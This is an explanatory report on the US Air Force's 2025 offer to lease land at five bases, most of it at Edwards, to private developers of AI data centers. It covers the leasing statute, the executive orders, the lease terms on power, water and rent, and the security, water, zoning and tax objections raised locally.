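# The US Air Force's 2025 offer of base land for private AI data centers

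## Military land leases and the executive orders behind the offer

On 15 October 2025 the Department of the Air Force (DAF), the military department that contains the US Air Force and the Space Force, invited private companies to lease land on five of its bases and build artificial intelligence (AI) data centers there. These data centers hold the computer chips that train and run AI models, and a large one draws as much electricity as a city. The companies would build at their own expense and pay to use the land, which the federal government would still own. The offer covered 3,101 acres, two-thirds of it at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force offers federal land for private-sector AI data centers*. The other four bases were Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey.

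The Air Force Civil Engineer Center (AFCEC), which manages the Department of the Air Force's real estate, ran the offer through a request for lease proposal (RFLP), a document inviting bids to lease the land. The department explained in its notice that it would select "potential lessees" for negotiations, and that they might not get a lease if the talks failed.

The notice drew its authority from a 1956 statute that lets the armed forces rent out property and from two executive orders, which are written directions from the president to federal agencies. Only the statute grants the power to lease.

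### What the leasing statute allows

Under 10 U.S.C. § 2667, a military department may lease land only if it controls the land, does not need it "for the time" for public use, and the land is not "excess property", which a separate statute defines as property that the head of an agency has decided the agency does not need. The department can therefore lease land that it has no current use for but has not decided to give up. Congress deleted the "for the time" condition in 2000 and restored it in 2008, according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes.

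An enhanced use lease is a long lease of such land to an outside party in return for cash or services. The phrase appears once in section 2667, undefined, in a paragraph about shops and similar facilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Outleasing and Enhanced Use Leases* (2019) explains that these leases appeal to the military because it has run-down buildings and empty land that it does not want to label excess and has no money to improve. Within the DAF, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Installations approves each lease, and AFCEC develops and manages it.

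The lessee must pay at least the lease's appraised fair market value. The service secretary determines that value, so the landlord sets the minimum rent. The lessee can pay in cash or in kind, and in-kind payment can include a wide range of works and services, such as repairs, new buildings and utilities. Since 2017, the clause on utilities has required the military to prioritize keeping power on when the commercial grid fails.

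Different rules apply to cash rent and in-kind payment. Cash rent goes into a special Treasury account, and the DAF can spend it only in the amounts that Congress appropriates. At least half must be available for the base that earned it, for purposes such as upkeep, construction and utilities. In-kind payment does not go into that account. The DAF can accept in-kind payment at any property it controls, and new buildings accepted as rent are exempt from the section of the US Code under which Congress authorizes military construction. A base commander who wants a backup power plant therefore has a good reason to prefer receiving the plant as rent instead of cash.

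By default, a lease may last no more than five years and the government may revoke it at any time, which are poor terms for anyone putting up an expensive building. The secretary can waive either condition by determining that doing so would promote the national defense or be in the public interest. A data center developer needs a longer lease and would badly want one that the government cannot revoke at will. Long leases are not unusual, though. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) notes that recent Army solicitations allow data center leases of up to 50 years.

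Other provisions matter for a project of this size:

- The department must choose the lessee by competition if the lease runs for more than a year or is worth more than $100,000, unless the secretary finds that competition would not serve the public interest.
- The lease may not commit the Defense Department to paying the lessee more than $500,000 a year. The DAF kept the option of buying computing or power from the data centers, but any large purchase would need a separate agreement.
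- State and local governments may tax the lessee's interest in the property.
- The lessee may build to commercial standards, with security safeguards that suit the location.

Congress may also require a formal assessment of effects on the local electric grid before the military signs, extends or renews certain enhanced use leases. The proposed requirement is in Section 315 of the Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027, in the text on Bill Sponsor, and covers leases for "infrastructure, facility modernization, or energy production of the Department of Defense". It is not obvious that those words cover a private company's data center. The bill was not yet law in mid-October 2026, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version from the full House with one that had cleared only the Senate committee.

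### The solar lease at Edwards

Edwards already had a large enhanced use lease. In November 2018, the Air Force and the renewable energy company Terra-Gen signed a 35-year agreement for a solar plant on the northwest corner of the base, according to Bela's *AFIMSC collaboration with local community, industry brings solar power to Edwards AFB*. AFIMSC is the Air Force Installation and Mission Support Center, AFCEC's parent organization.

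After that signing, Terra-Gen still had to wait for an environmental review before it could start building. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study environmental effects before it takes an action such as signing a lease, and the Air Force prepared a full environmental impact statement for this project. It approved the project on 23 November 2020, according to AFIMSC's *AF environmental study greenlights Edwards solar project*. Terra-Gen's subsidiaries could sign the site leases that authorized construction only after that approval, and they took the land in stages. The parcel lay in an archaeological district, so the base also agreed with regulators and local tribes on how to avoid sensitive sites and recover artifacts. Bela puts the total at more than 120 mitigation requirements. The plant opened on 2 February 2023, a little over four years after the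 original agreement.

The rent is modest. In 2020 the Air Force expected up to $80 million over 35 years, depending on how much of a 4,000-acre parcel Terra-Gen developed. By the opening the estimate was "over $75.8 million", the figure in the 412th Test Wing's *Largest Private-Public Collaboration in Department of Defense History Reflects Commitment to Clean* (2023). The company's own fact sheet, Terra-Gen's *Edwards Sanborn (EdSan) Solar Storage* (2026), still carried that number in April 2026. It works out at about $2.2 million a year. Bela gives the leased area as 2,600 acres, which makes the rent roughly $830 per acre per year. (Dividing by the full 4,000 acres gives about $540, but that was the area under study and not the area under lease.)

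These figures are averages of a forecast, and rent for desert land under solar panels is a weak guide to the price of a data center site with power lines and fiber nearby. At the solar rate, all 3,101 acres in the October 2025 offer would earn about $2.6 million a year, while the DAF wanted each project to involve at least $500 million in capital spending. Unless appraisers valued the data center land many times higher, rent alone would give the Air Force little reason to lease it.

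An earlier solar project at Edwards evidently never led to a working plant, even though its developer, Renewable Ventures, had won exclusive access to the site. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the company had the first option to lease the 3,288 acres, and that officials expected a signed lease in late 2012 and construction the year after. But Bela's list of the Air Force's solar leases in 2023 has five entries, and the only one at Edwards is Terra-Gen's.

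### What the executive orders added

The plan to put AI data centers on military land began under President Biden. His Executive Order 14141 of 14 January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites if possible, seek bids by the end of March and name any winners by the end of June. The target was for the data centers to be in full operation on new clean power by the end of 2027. President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025.

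The DAF's notice cites two quite different orders by Trump. Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), concerns AI policy in general. The order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and directed agencies to review what they had done under an earlier Biden order on AI safety. It contains nothing about federal land, military bases or permits, so it is only background to a ground lease.

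The relevant order is Executive Order 14318 of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Section 9(b) directs the Secretary of Defense to lease available land on military installations competitively for "Qualifying Projects", and to identify sites there for supporting infrastructure such as power equipment. The leases are to support the department's "energy, workforce, and mission needs", subject to security considerations. The secretary is to act "as and when" he thinks it necessary or desirable, with no deadline or minimum number of sites, whereas Biden's order set both. Trump's order creates no new leasing power, and instead relies on section 2667 "or other applicable law". The Army used the same statute and order for its own data center leases, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement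 with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*.

Much of the rest of the order is about permits. It directs agencies to look for categorical exclusions, which are classes of action that normally need no detailed NEPA study, and to create new ones for work on qualifying projects. It opens a federal program for tracking and speeding up permits to these projects, and it directs the Environmental Protection Agency to change air, water and waste rules that affect them. It also presumes that federal financial help worth less than half a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. That presumption covers loans, grants and tax incentives but not leases of base land, and the order contains no exemption for such leases.

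The order defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new load dedicated to AI inference (running a finished model), training, simulation or synthetic data generation. Such a project, or one that supplies its components or infrastructure, is a qualifying project if it meets any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as determined by the Secretary of Commerce;
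- it adds more than 100 MW of electric load;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy has otherwise designated it as qualifying.

A project has to pass only one of the tests, because they are joined by "or". A facility must need more than 100 MW of new load to count as a data center project, so any data center project has in effect already passed the second test, whatever it costs and whether or not it is related to defense.

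The DAF's notice was stricter than the order. The department asked for qualifying projects "as defined in" the order, but described them as needing both more than 100 MW of new load and at least $500 million in capital spending. It was free to ask for more than the order did, though the wording leaves some doubt about whether it meant to.

### The request at Davis-Monthan in March 2025

Breaking Defense called the October offer the Defense Department's first concrete step under the July order. The Air Force had been testing the idea since before the order. On 24 March 2025, Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Tucson published a request for information, the *Commercial Data Center RFI* (2025), which asked whether companies would want to lease land south of the flightline for a commercial data center of 500 MW or more. The base was surveying the market and did not seek bids or select a company.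 The parcel was 330 acres, and the base thought it could reach 620 by adding an abandoned landfill and other nearby property.

Biden's order was still in force that week, and its deadline for seeking bids was seven days away. The request cites Order 14179 and two Trump orders on energy, but not Biden's order. It also suggests natural gas as a possible source of on-site power. Biden's clean-power terms would have allowed gas only if the plant captured nearly all of its carbon.

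The base wanted electricity in return for the land. The lease would be "cash neutral", meaning the developer would pay the land's fair market value in kind, by supplying equipment that let Davis-Monthan run independently of the utility grid for at least seven days at 30 to 40 MW. That would take between 5,040 and 6,720 megawatt-hours. At the same load, the batteries at Terra-Gen's development in and around Edwards, which Bela puts at 3,287 megawatt-hours, would run down in three and a half to four and a half days. A developer at Davis-Monthan would almost certainly have to install generators and store fuel, and the request lists both among the technologies of interest. It was unclear whether the land was worth that much in rent, and the base asked companies to propose a different kind of deal if they had a better one.

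By October the DAF had changed what it wanted in return for its land. In the notice for the five bases, it asked for money and required only a right of first refusal on power. A developer who built generators on the site would have to offer the electricity to the base before anyone else.

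## The five sites and the terms of the lease

Most of the land on offer was in the California desert. Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* gives the acreage at each base, and the five figures add up to the 3,101 acres in the request for lease proposal:

| Base | State | Acres offered, October 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards | California | 2,115 | 68% |
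| Davis-Monthan | Arizona | 300 | 10% |
| Arnold | Tennessee | 274 | 9% |
| Robins | Georgia | 219 | 7% |
| Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst | New Jersey | 193 | 6% |
| Total | | 3,101 | 100% |

Arnold has since dropped out. Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* announced on 1 June 2026 that companies would submit no proposals for the Tennessee parcels. Proposals had been due on 29 May.

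Electricity was likely to be harder to find than land, since even the smaller sites had room for a large data center. In March 2025 Davis-Monthan had asked about a data center of 500 MW or more on up to 620 acres, which is about 0.8 MW per acre. At that density the 193 acres in New Jersey would hold about 155 MW, and Edwards about 1,700 MW. The March figure allowed for generators and other equipment on the site, so a developer that bought all its power from the grid could presumably build more densely.

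According to the *Commercial Data Center RFI*, a main gas pipeline crosses the land that Davis-Monthan described in March, and high-voltage lines and a utility's power generation lie to the southwest. The regional utilities had also committed to expanding capacity for the base. But the land is next to a flightline, and any developer would have to coordinate its plans with the flightline's exclusion zone.

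### The parcels at Edwards

Edwards offered seven parcels around the inside of its perimeter, according to *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, a U.S. Air Force page on the base's website. The page lists four parcels in Kern County, totaling more than 1,100 acres, and three in Los Angeles County, totaling 1,000, which is consistent with the total of 2,115.

The sizes of the individual sites do not add up to the stated total. The page lists one site of 347 and 166 acres on either side of a railroad, and four others of 330, 567, 136 and 455 acres. Together these come to about 2,001 acres, which is 114 short, and make six pieces of land instead of seven. The list most likely omits a parcel of about 114 acres, which would be just big enough, since every site was to have more than 100 acres, but this is a guess.

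The location at the edge of the base matters because the DAF hoped to move the perimeter fence. Construction workers and data center staff could then reach the site without going through base security every day. Where moving the fence was not feasible, they would have to meet the base's security requirements.

The page also advertises the "security and tax benefits of military-patrolled federal property". But a data center separated from the rest of the base by a new fence might get less of that security, and the lessee could still be taxed by state and local governments.

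Southern California Edison, the regional electric utility, has a substation at the northeast corner of Edwards. Power lines of 220 and 500 kilovolts run just outside the fence there and, according to the page, belong to the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power. Pacific Gas and Electric has a natural gas pipeline to the base. The site also has rights-of-way for fiber and room for solar panels, and underground heat in the region could drive a geothermal power plant.

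A developer can draw 100 MW from a transmission line near the site only if the utility has the capacity to spare and agrees to the connection. Geothermal power would take longer, since someone would first have to drill for it and build the plant.

### Who could bid

The notice set two tests of size, 100 MW of new load and $500 million in capital spending. The spending test was easier to meet, because $500 million for 100 MW is $5 million per megawatt, and an AI data center costs several times that, including chips.

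A project could meet the power requirement without reaching 100 MW when it opened. In the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* (FAQ), which Edwards, Davis-Monthan and Arnold all posted on their websites, the DAF said it would consider projects built in phases if they would reach 100 MW "in a reasonable timeframe". It cited limits on utility capacity and the time it takes to build generators. It wanted bids for phased projects to include a roadmap.

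A developer could, for example, open a 40 MW building with the power the local utility had available, then add a second and a third as new lines or generators came into service. The FAQ does not define a reasonable timeframe, so bidders had to guess how long the DAF would wait.

The requirement for the bidder's own record was much harder to meet. The DAF wanted proof of "at least three completed AI data center projects drawing over 100 MW" of new contracted power, all developed within the last three years, Breaking Defense reported. Defense One took this to mean at least 100 MW each, which is the natural reading. Three years before the bid deadline was November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and few companies can have finished three AI data centers of that size since then. The condition favored the largest cloud companies and the developers who build for them, and it shut out newcomers,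 even those with plenty of money and a good plan.

That seems to have been the intention. Benjamin Kindt, the Air Force's chief of real estate development, said in a news release that the department was focused on "selecting an industry leader as a lease applicant". The department had some reason to be choosy after the first solar project at Edwards evidently came to nothing.

### The rent and the length of the lease

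On top of rent at or above fair market value, the developer would make a one-time payment, estimated at $250,000, to cover the government's administrative expenses. That is trivial for a $500 million project, but it is about as much as a year's rent on 300 acres of empty desert, which would be about $249,000 at Terra-Gen's solar rate of roughly $830 per acre per year.

The DAF's preferred form of payment changed during 2025. In March, Davis-Monthan wanted backup power equipment instead of cash. In the U.S. Air Force's *AFCEC-25-R-0002 NOTICE OF INTENT* (2025), published on 4 September, the department was "primarily seeking ground lease payments". It would consider energy resilience (the ability to keep the power on when the grid fails) as additional payment, but only from bidders who planned to generate power. In the October notice, it sought "monetary consideration".

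The department still allowed payment in kind but no longer made it central to the deal. The FAQ expected "cash and/or in-kind consideration of monetary value", and the Edwards page mentions in-kind revenue for base gyms and chapels. Developers probably preferred paying rent, because its cost is predictable, while a promise to keep a military base running for a week requires a second construction project with its own risks.

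The lease could run for up to 50 years, compared with 35 for Terra-Gen's solar agreement. *Air Force planning to lease land at bases for commercial AI* (Mesch, 2025) quotes the solicitation as allowing a longer term if the bidder proposed one and it "promotes national defense or is in the Government's interest". Defense Daily's *USAF Lease Of Space For AI Data Centers At Five Bases* reports that AFCEC's parent organization confirmed this exception in reply to an industry question.

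Operators replace AI chips every few years, so the lessee would refit its buildings many times during a 50-year lease. The long term is more useful for the buildings and the power connection, which last longer, and for lenders who want to know that the borrower can stay on the land.

### From selection to signature

Bidders had 30 days, until 5 p.m. Central Time on 14 November 2025. The history in the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025) shows that the DAF updated the notice on 21 October and 4 November without moving the deadline. The September notice had given companies about six weeks' warning, but it described the sites only as "one or more Air Force installations". Companies could bid for only the bases they thought commercially viable.

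The department aimed to approve its selections by 12 January 2026. A chosen company would still be only a potential lessee, with no right to build anything.

After selecting a developer, the DAF would approve a preliminary scope of work describing what the developer planned to build. The department would decide what kind of NEPA review the project needed once the developer had worked out the plans in enough detail. It would finish that review, and any others required by law, before signing the lease. Defense News reported much the same order, with the environmental assessments and further design work both coming after the award.

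Under this order of events, a selected company would spend money on design and negotiation while the project could still fail, either because the talks broke down or because the review turned up a problem. The DAF left open in its FAQ whether a data center would need a full environmental impact statement, the most detailed kind of NEPA study. The Terra-Gen solar plant at Edwards did need one, and two years passed between the original agreement and the Air Force's approval. A similar delay after January 2026 would put the first lease signature in early 2028.

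### Power and water

The solicitation required the developer to obtain "any and all utilities", including power and water, "at its sole cost and expense", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. The developer could not rely on the base's own supply.

A developer could buy all of its power from the grid and still qualify. If it chose to include a power plant on the site, it had to meet a further condition, which the DAF described in two different ways.

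The Department of the Air Force wrote in the notice that it would require "the first right of refusal to power generation", with no limit on when the base could use it. That wording would let the base claim the generators' output on any day, perhaps because it was cheaper than the utility's power. In the FAQ, the department required the right only "during a grid outage".

Most developers would prefer the FAQ's version, but it also has a drawback for them. During an outage the data center would have lost its own grid supply, so the developer would most want to keep the power then. The DAF left the details of any supply to separate negotiations, and the lease would have to settle which wording applied.

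A 100 MW data center, the smallest size permitted, would use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly. In March 2025, Davis-Monthan had sought 30 to 40 MW of backup power, so the data center would draw 2.5 to 3.3 times as much as the base wanted for emergencies. The energy needed to run the base on backup power for seven days would run the data center for 50 to 67 hours.

If the developer's generators exactly match its 100 MW load, the data center would lose 30 to 40 percent of its power when the grid fails and the base claims its 30 to 40 MW. A 500 MW data center with matching generators would lose only 6 to 8 percent, which its operator could probably manage by pausing some work. A phased project would be most exposed, because a first phase with 40 MW of generators could lose all its power. These are Davis-Monthan's numbers, and another base might need more or less, but the condition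 affects a large project less than a small one.

A right of first refusal was worth much less to the base than the March plan, which had included upgraded distribution lines and the controls for a microgrid, a local network that can operate when cut off from the main one. The October terms required a developer to offer the base power only if the developer had generators, and the base could use that power only if someone had already built the connection.

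The terms for water were less specific. The DAF expressed "heightened interest" in water-efficient technology, but the FAQ sets no cap on how much water a data center could use.

Each bidder had to submit a mitigation and contingency plan for both power and water, explaining how it would protect supplies to the base and its neighbors. The DAF gave two different standards for these plans in the FAQ. Under one answer, bidders had to ensure that the project did not affect the service life, resilience or capacity of local utilities. Under another, they had to show how they would "minimize and mitigate" the effects on access, price and reliability. The second standard gives developers more latitude and is more realistic, because any project that adds 100 MW to a local grid will have some effect on it.

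The plans would also differ by state. In a regulated electricity market, where one utility typically generates and delivers the power, a bidder had to state how the local utilities would support the project. The DAF said that deregulated markets, where separate companies compete to generate power, would require additional coordination. The Edwards page describes California as deregulated but notes that utilities such as Southern California Edison can own power plants.

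### Ownership and use

The companies would pay for, own, operate and maintain the data centers, but they would not own the land. The DAF told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an internal analysis in 2025 had found that using private expertise was the best way to get AI data centers built. It also wanted to speed up the projects and "obtain value" from its property.

The DAF said in the FAQ that the data centers would "primarily support commercial use" and were not meant mainly for military data. When a reporter asked whether they would run military AI projects or those of outside organizations, an Air Force official replied, "This is an opportunity for outside organizations." This is slightly at odds with the July executive order, under which the leases were meant to support the Defense Department's own needs. The rent and the possibility of emergency power meet some of those needs, but the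 computing need not meet any.

The DAF also had no obligation to buy anything from the data centers, and in the FAQ it described buying computing as "not currently contemplated". If an owner persuaded some part of the Air Force or Space Force to buy computing, the two would negotiate a separate agreement outside the lease. A bidder therefore had to convince lenders that the project could succeed with commercial customers alone.

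## Objections over security, water and power, and the Air Force's answers

The data centers' commercial purpose drew criticism before the bids were due. Stacie Pettyjohn, director of the defense program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that the plan seemed "purely commercial and transactional". She saw it as part of a wider policy of blurring the line between government and private business, as authoritarian states like China do. She also worried about spies and saboteurs, and about whether the military would ever get the land back.

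### Security and control of the land

Pettyjohn argued that letting many people onto a base leaves "a lot of room for potential espionage". Most of the land is at Edwards, where the Air Force tests aircraft. Construction would bring in large crews, and technicians and suppliers would then come and go for decades.

An Air Force spokesperson promised "proper security precautions" without giving details. The only concrete measure is a plan to move the perimeter fence, where feasible, to leave the data center outside the guarded area.

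Moving the base fence inward, so that a data center sits outside it, would stop the center's workers from wandering toward the flightline. But the base might not vet those workers, since the U.S. Air Force mentioned security requirements only for sites where it could not move the fence. Unvetted people could then work closer to the base's facilities than the public can get today. At Edwards, they could be up to a mile closer, because the largest parcel listed there, at 567 acres, would be nearly a mile across if it were square.

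The public notice and the FAQ contain no limits on foreign investors, equipment or customers. A lease could add such limits, which may matter as much to security as the fence around the base.

Pettyjohn said the government might be ceding property that it would "never get control over again". Legally, this is too strong, because the government would still own the land and the lease would expire, normally within 50 years. The DAF could also revoke the lease at any time, unless the secretary waived that power.

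The secretary's power to waive revocation is the weak point, since developers and their lenders would want the waiver. The 1947 leasing statute, quoted in *Fort Dix Apartments v. Wrightstown* on Justia, was stricter and made every lease revocable "during a national emergency declared by the President". Section 2667, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, has no such clause. It also allows a lease to give the tenant the first right to buy the land if the government revokes the lease in order to sell. If the secretary waived revocation, the DAF might have to wait until the late 2070s to recover a site, or pay the developer to leave.

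Pettyjohn also said she had "never heard of something like this before", meaning public land leased to private companies for their own use. But Terra-Gen already leases 2,600 acres at Edwards for its solar plant, more than the 2,115 acres offered there for data centers. The DAF had also tried to lease about 18 acres at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi for what its *Request for Lease Proposal* called "private commercial (non-Federal government) use".

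The legal arrangement was not new, but a data center is a very different tenant from a solar plant. A solar plant adds power to the grid and needs few people once it is running, while a data center takes power from the grid, needs staff around the clock and replaces its chips every few years. It also runs computing jobs for customers the Air Force may know nothing about. Pettyjohn's worry about espionage applies much more to a data center than to a solar plant.

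### Project Blue and the opposition in Tucson

The best-documented local opposition was in Tucson, where residents had just fought another data center, Project Blue. The developer Beale Infrastructure is building that campus on 290 acres southeast of the city. In June 2025 the Pima County supervisors agreed to sell Beale the land and change its zoning. Within weeks a loose coalition had formed against the project, according to AZ Luminaria's *The Project Blue data center sprang up fast. So did the organizing* (2025).

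In August the Tucson City Council voted unanimously not to annex the site and refused to supply water for cooling. In response, Beale switched to air cooling and went ahead on county land. In *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, Kunichoff (2026) reported on 4 December that the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028. State permits let the owner of the project's wells take 96 acre-feet (about 31 million gallons) of groundwater a year.

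The No Desert Data Centers Coalition, which had campaigned against Project Blue, opposed the Davis-Monthan site as soon as it learned of the offer. "We just heard about it," Lee Ziesche, a member, said in KGUN's *Davis-Monthan could be site for a datacenter*. The coalition told the Arizona Daily Star that it would do everything it could to stop the project, because data centers use too much water and energy for the region. It also accused technology companies of building infrastructure for surveillance and suspected that developers were secretly planning more data centers. According to the coalition, more than 350 residents attended a county meeting on 21 October to oppose any data center in the desert. An online petition, *Stop New Data Centers in Tucson*, opposed both the Davis-Monthan site and a 600-acre site proposed by a Beale subsidiary in the suburb of Marana.

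Beale responded to objections over water by turning to air cooling, and a developer at Davis-Monthan could do the same. Many data centers evaporate water to carry away heat. Air-cooled ones use fans and chillers, which need very little water but can use more electricity. The coalition replied that this would "simply move the water burden from on-site to upstream energy production", since many power plants also evaporate water, and that it would still raise electric bills.

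The argument is correct, but the size of the effect depends on the type of power plant. A 100 MW data center running at full power all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If the plants supplying it evaporated 35 gallons per megawatt-hour, they would use about 31 million gallons a year, as much as Project Blue's wells may pump. Coal and gas plants with cooling towers typically evaporate several times that much per megawatt-hour, while solar panels and wind turbines use almost no water.

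Air cooling greatly reduces the water used at the site. A typical very large data center uses about a million gallons a day, according to *Policy Notes* (2026) from the Pinelands Alliance, a New Jersey conservation group, while Project Blue's permits allow about 85,000. The power plants may also draw on a different water source from Tucson's, in which case shifting water use from the site to the plants would help the city even if it did not help Arizona as a whole.

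The DAF's terms required the developer to pay for its own power, but that may not fully protect other customers from higher electric bills. When a utility builds lines and power plants to serve a huge new user, other customers' bills depend on how regulators divide the cost.

### What the mitigation plan binds a developer to

The DAF's main answer on water and power was to require each bidder to submit a mitigation and contingency plan. The Arizona Daily Star quotes the solicitation as requiring the plan to ensure "access to affordable, reliable and quality utilities". Developers also had to use the land in a way that "supports positive relations" with local governments and neighboring communities. These aims are so broad that it would be hard to prove a developer had failed to meet them.

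A bidder's plan on its own binds the developer to very little. The U.S. Air Force notice uses the words "legally binding" only for the written lease, which comes at the end of negotiations. The plan's promises would become enforceable if the Department of the Air Force (DAF) wrote them into that lease, and the DAF would be the one to enforce them. A neighbor whose well ran dry would not be a party to the lease and probably could not sue under it.

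The DAF would have mixed motives as an enforcer. It would collect rent from the developer, but its base would depend on the same grid as the neighbors and perhaps the same groundwater. It would therefore share their concerns about supply more than their concerns about price.

The NEPA review may be a stronger safeguard, because the DAF can attach specific conditions to its approval, as it did with the more than 120 mitigation requirements for the Edwards solar plant. The DAF could also have been more specific from the start, as the Army was when it offered land at nine bases in November 2026 and told bidders to avoid using aquifers and to prefer sources such as repurposed industrial water (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*).

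One question in the DAF's FAQ was whether the department had informed state and local governments and utilities about the potential leases. The department listed what bidders would have to demonstrate but did not say whether it had informed anyone.

### City zoning and state well rules

Tucson's mayor and council adopted strict rules for large data centers on 5 August 2026 by 6 votes to 1, and the rules took effect on 4 September (City of Tucson, *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers*, 2026). A developer must go through a public hearing and win the council's approval. It must also build away from homes, limit noise, show that it has enough water and power, and disclose its energy sources.

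It is doubtful that these rules apply to a private tenant at Davis-Monthan. Section 2667 expressly lets state and local governments tax a tenant, but it has no similar provision for zoning or building permits. Federal law overrides conflicting local law, and a city generally cannot zone the federal government's own activities. The law is less settled for a commercial building that a private company owns on leased federal land, and the answer may depend on how much authority the state gave up when the federal government acquired the land.

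Reporters covering similar disputes in 2026 doubted that local governments had much power to block data centers. *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site* (Elmer, 2026) reports that San Diego's city government would be "near powerless" to stop one on federal property there, despite a proposed ban. The headline of WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition, but local leaders may be powerless* (2026) suggests the same about military bases. In Alaska, where the DAF later offered more land, the Fairbanks borough asked the state and federal governments for a moratorium (KUAC, 2026).

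Boulder City, Nevada, is fighting a data center planned for land controlled by the federal Bureau of Land Management. Plautz wrote in *Nevada town battles Trump admin over data center* (July 2026) that the outcome could set a precedent. Until the law is clearer, Tucson's rules may make the base more attractive, because a developer there could hope to skip the city's review.

Withholding city water may not stop a data center at Davis-Monthan either, because the base uses its own wells, as KGUN pointed out. State regulators might have more influence. The Arizona Daily Star reported that if the project needed new wells, the Arizona Department of Water Resources would require the operator to show that its pumping would not cause significant declines in neighboring wells.

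That test protects the neighbors' wells but, as the newspaper describes it, does not limit the region's total water use. Project Blue got its state permits after the city rejected it. An air-cooled data center on the base would need far less water than a conventional one, so it might well pass the test too.

### Taxes on leased base land

The "tax benefits" that the U.S. Air Force advertised at Edwards are probably smaller than they sound, because section 2667(f) makes a tenant's interest in the land taxable. States can generally tax within federal areas inside their borders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taxing Authority in Federal Areas* (2022).

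Local governments have long used this power. In the 1950s a Nebraska county taxed a private company that had leased land from the Air Force. The company objected that the United States held title to the buildings. Nebraska's highest court ruled that Congress had nevertheless given the state the right to tax the company's interest, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1956. The Florida Attorney General later drew the same distinction for two leases on a military base there, concluding that the county could tax the tenant's interest but not the federal government's ownership of the land.

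A data center company would have an even weaker case for a tax exemption than the Nebraska company, because it would own its buildings and equipment outright. Only the government's ownership of the land would be untaxed, and desert land is a tiny share of the value of a project that costs at least $500 million. States and counties may offer tax breaks, but a developer could get many of those off the base too.

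### The case for jobs, revenue and backup power

Supporters argue that data centers bring investment and tax revenue. Beale said its Marana campus would bring $5 billion of investment, up to 400 permanent jobs and about 4,200 temporary construction jobs, the Arizona Daily Star reported. It expected $145 million in tax revenue over a decade, citing an analysis by the Chamber of Southern Arizona, a business group. For Project Blue, it promised about 180 permanent jobs and 3,000 temporary ones.

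Both projects would have 0.6 to 0.7 permanent jobs per acre. At the same density, the 300 acres at Davis-Monthan would support about 190 to 200 jobs, which is not many for so much land and power. Tax revenue is a better argument. At the Marana rate, 300 acres would bring in about $7 million a year, compared with rent of about $249,000 at the price Terra-Gen pays for desert land at Edwards. Data center land should rent for more than that, but state and local governments could still gain more from a project than the Air Force. These are a developer's forecasts, and Beale did not say how the taxes would be divided.

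In Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026), Chris Clark, who heads the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, said data centers suit rural areas because their small workforces put little strain on housing and schools. He expected one under construction nearby to generate more property tax value than all the county's residents combined. Another Georgia community was recruiting a data center after losing its largest employer and 70 percent of its tax base.

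A researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers* (2026) disagreed, calling data centers "a bad deal for communities on the local level" and citing tax breaks and the lack of jobs. Both could be right about different places, because a data center can rescue a poor county that taxes it properly but does little for one that has waived the taxes.

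The Air Force argues that the leases would help its own bases. It told developers at Edwards that they would improve the base's finances and could connect it to backup power. When it later offered land in Alaska, it said the leases would generate value that "directly supports our missions", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*. Backup power has since become a more pressing need because new Pentagon rules will require most US bases to be able to run on their own for at least three months, as Cook reported in November 2026. The right to buy a developer's power during an outage would meet that standard only if the developer had enough fuel to run its generators for that long.

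### Reactions near the other bases

In an August 2026 poll by the University of Pennsylvania, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area, and opposition had risen sharply in four months. People under 30 were the most opposed, according to Cook. The poll asked about data centers in general, and people might feel differently about one on a military base. They might also like it less if their local council had no vote on it.

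Officials near Robins in Georgia were wary of data centers but not hostile to them. "We currently are not looking for a data center," Dan Perdue, the chairman of Houston County, said in Houston Home Journal's *Houston County not seeking data centers*. Perdue wanted to see how other communities fared first, and doubted that homeowners would get the promised tax relief if the county cut a developer's taxes too far. The county's utility director estimated that building the water infrastructure for a data center would take a year and a half to two years. In neighboring Peach County, residents packed a meeting in Byron to oppose a different, rumored project, citing pollution, noise and higher bills, according to Houston Home Journal's *Peach County citizens take stance against data centers in their backyard*. These views were about data centers generally, not the offer at Robins.

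The local response near Edwards and Arnold is unclear. The Air Force said none of the Edwards parcels was near a populated area, so there may have been few neighbors to complain. Curlee told readers near Arnold about the offer in *AEDC land considered for AI Data Center*, but no company submitted a proposal for the base, which made any local objections moot.

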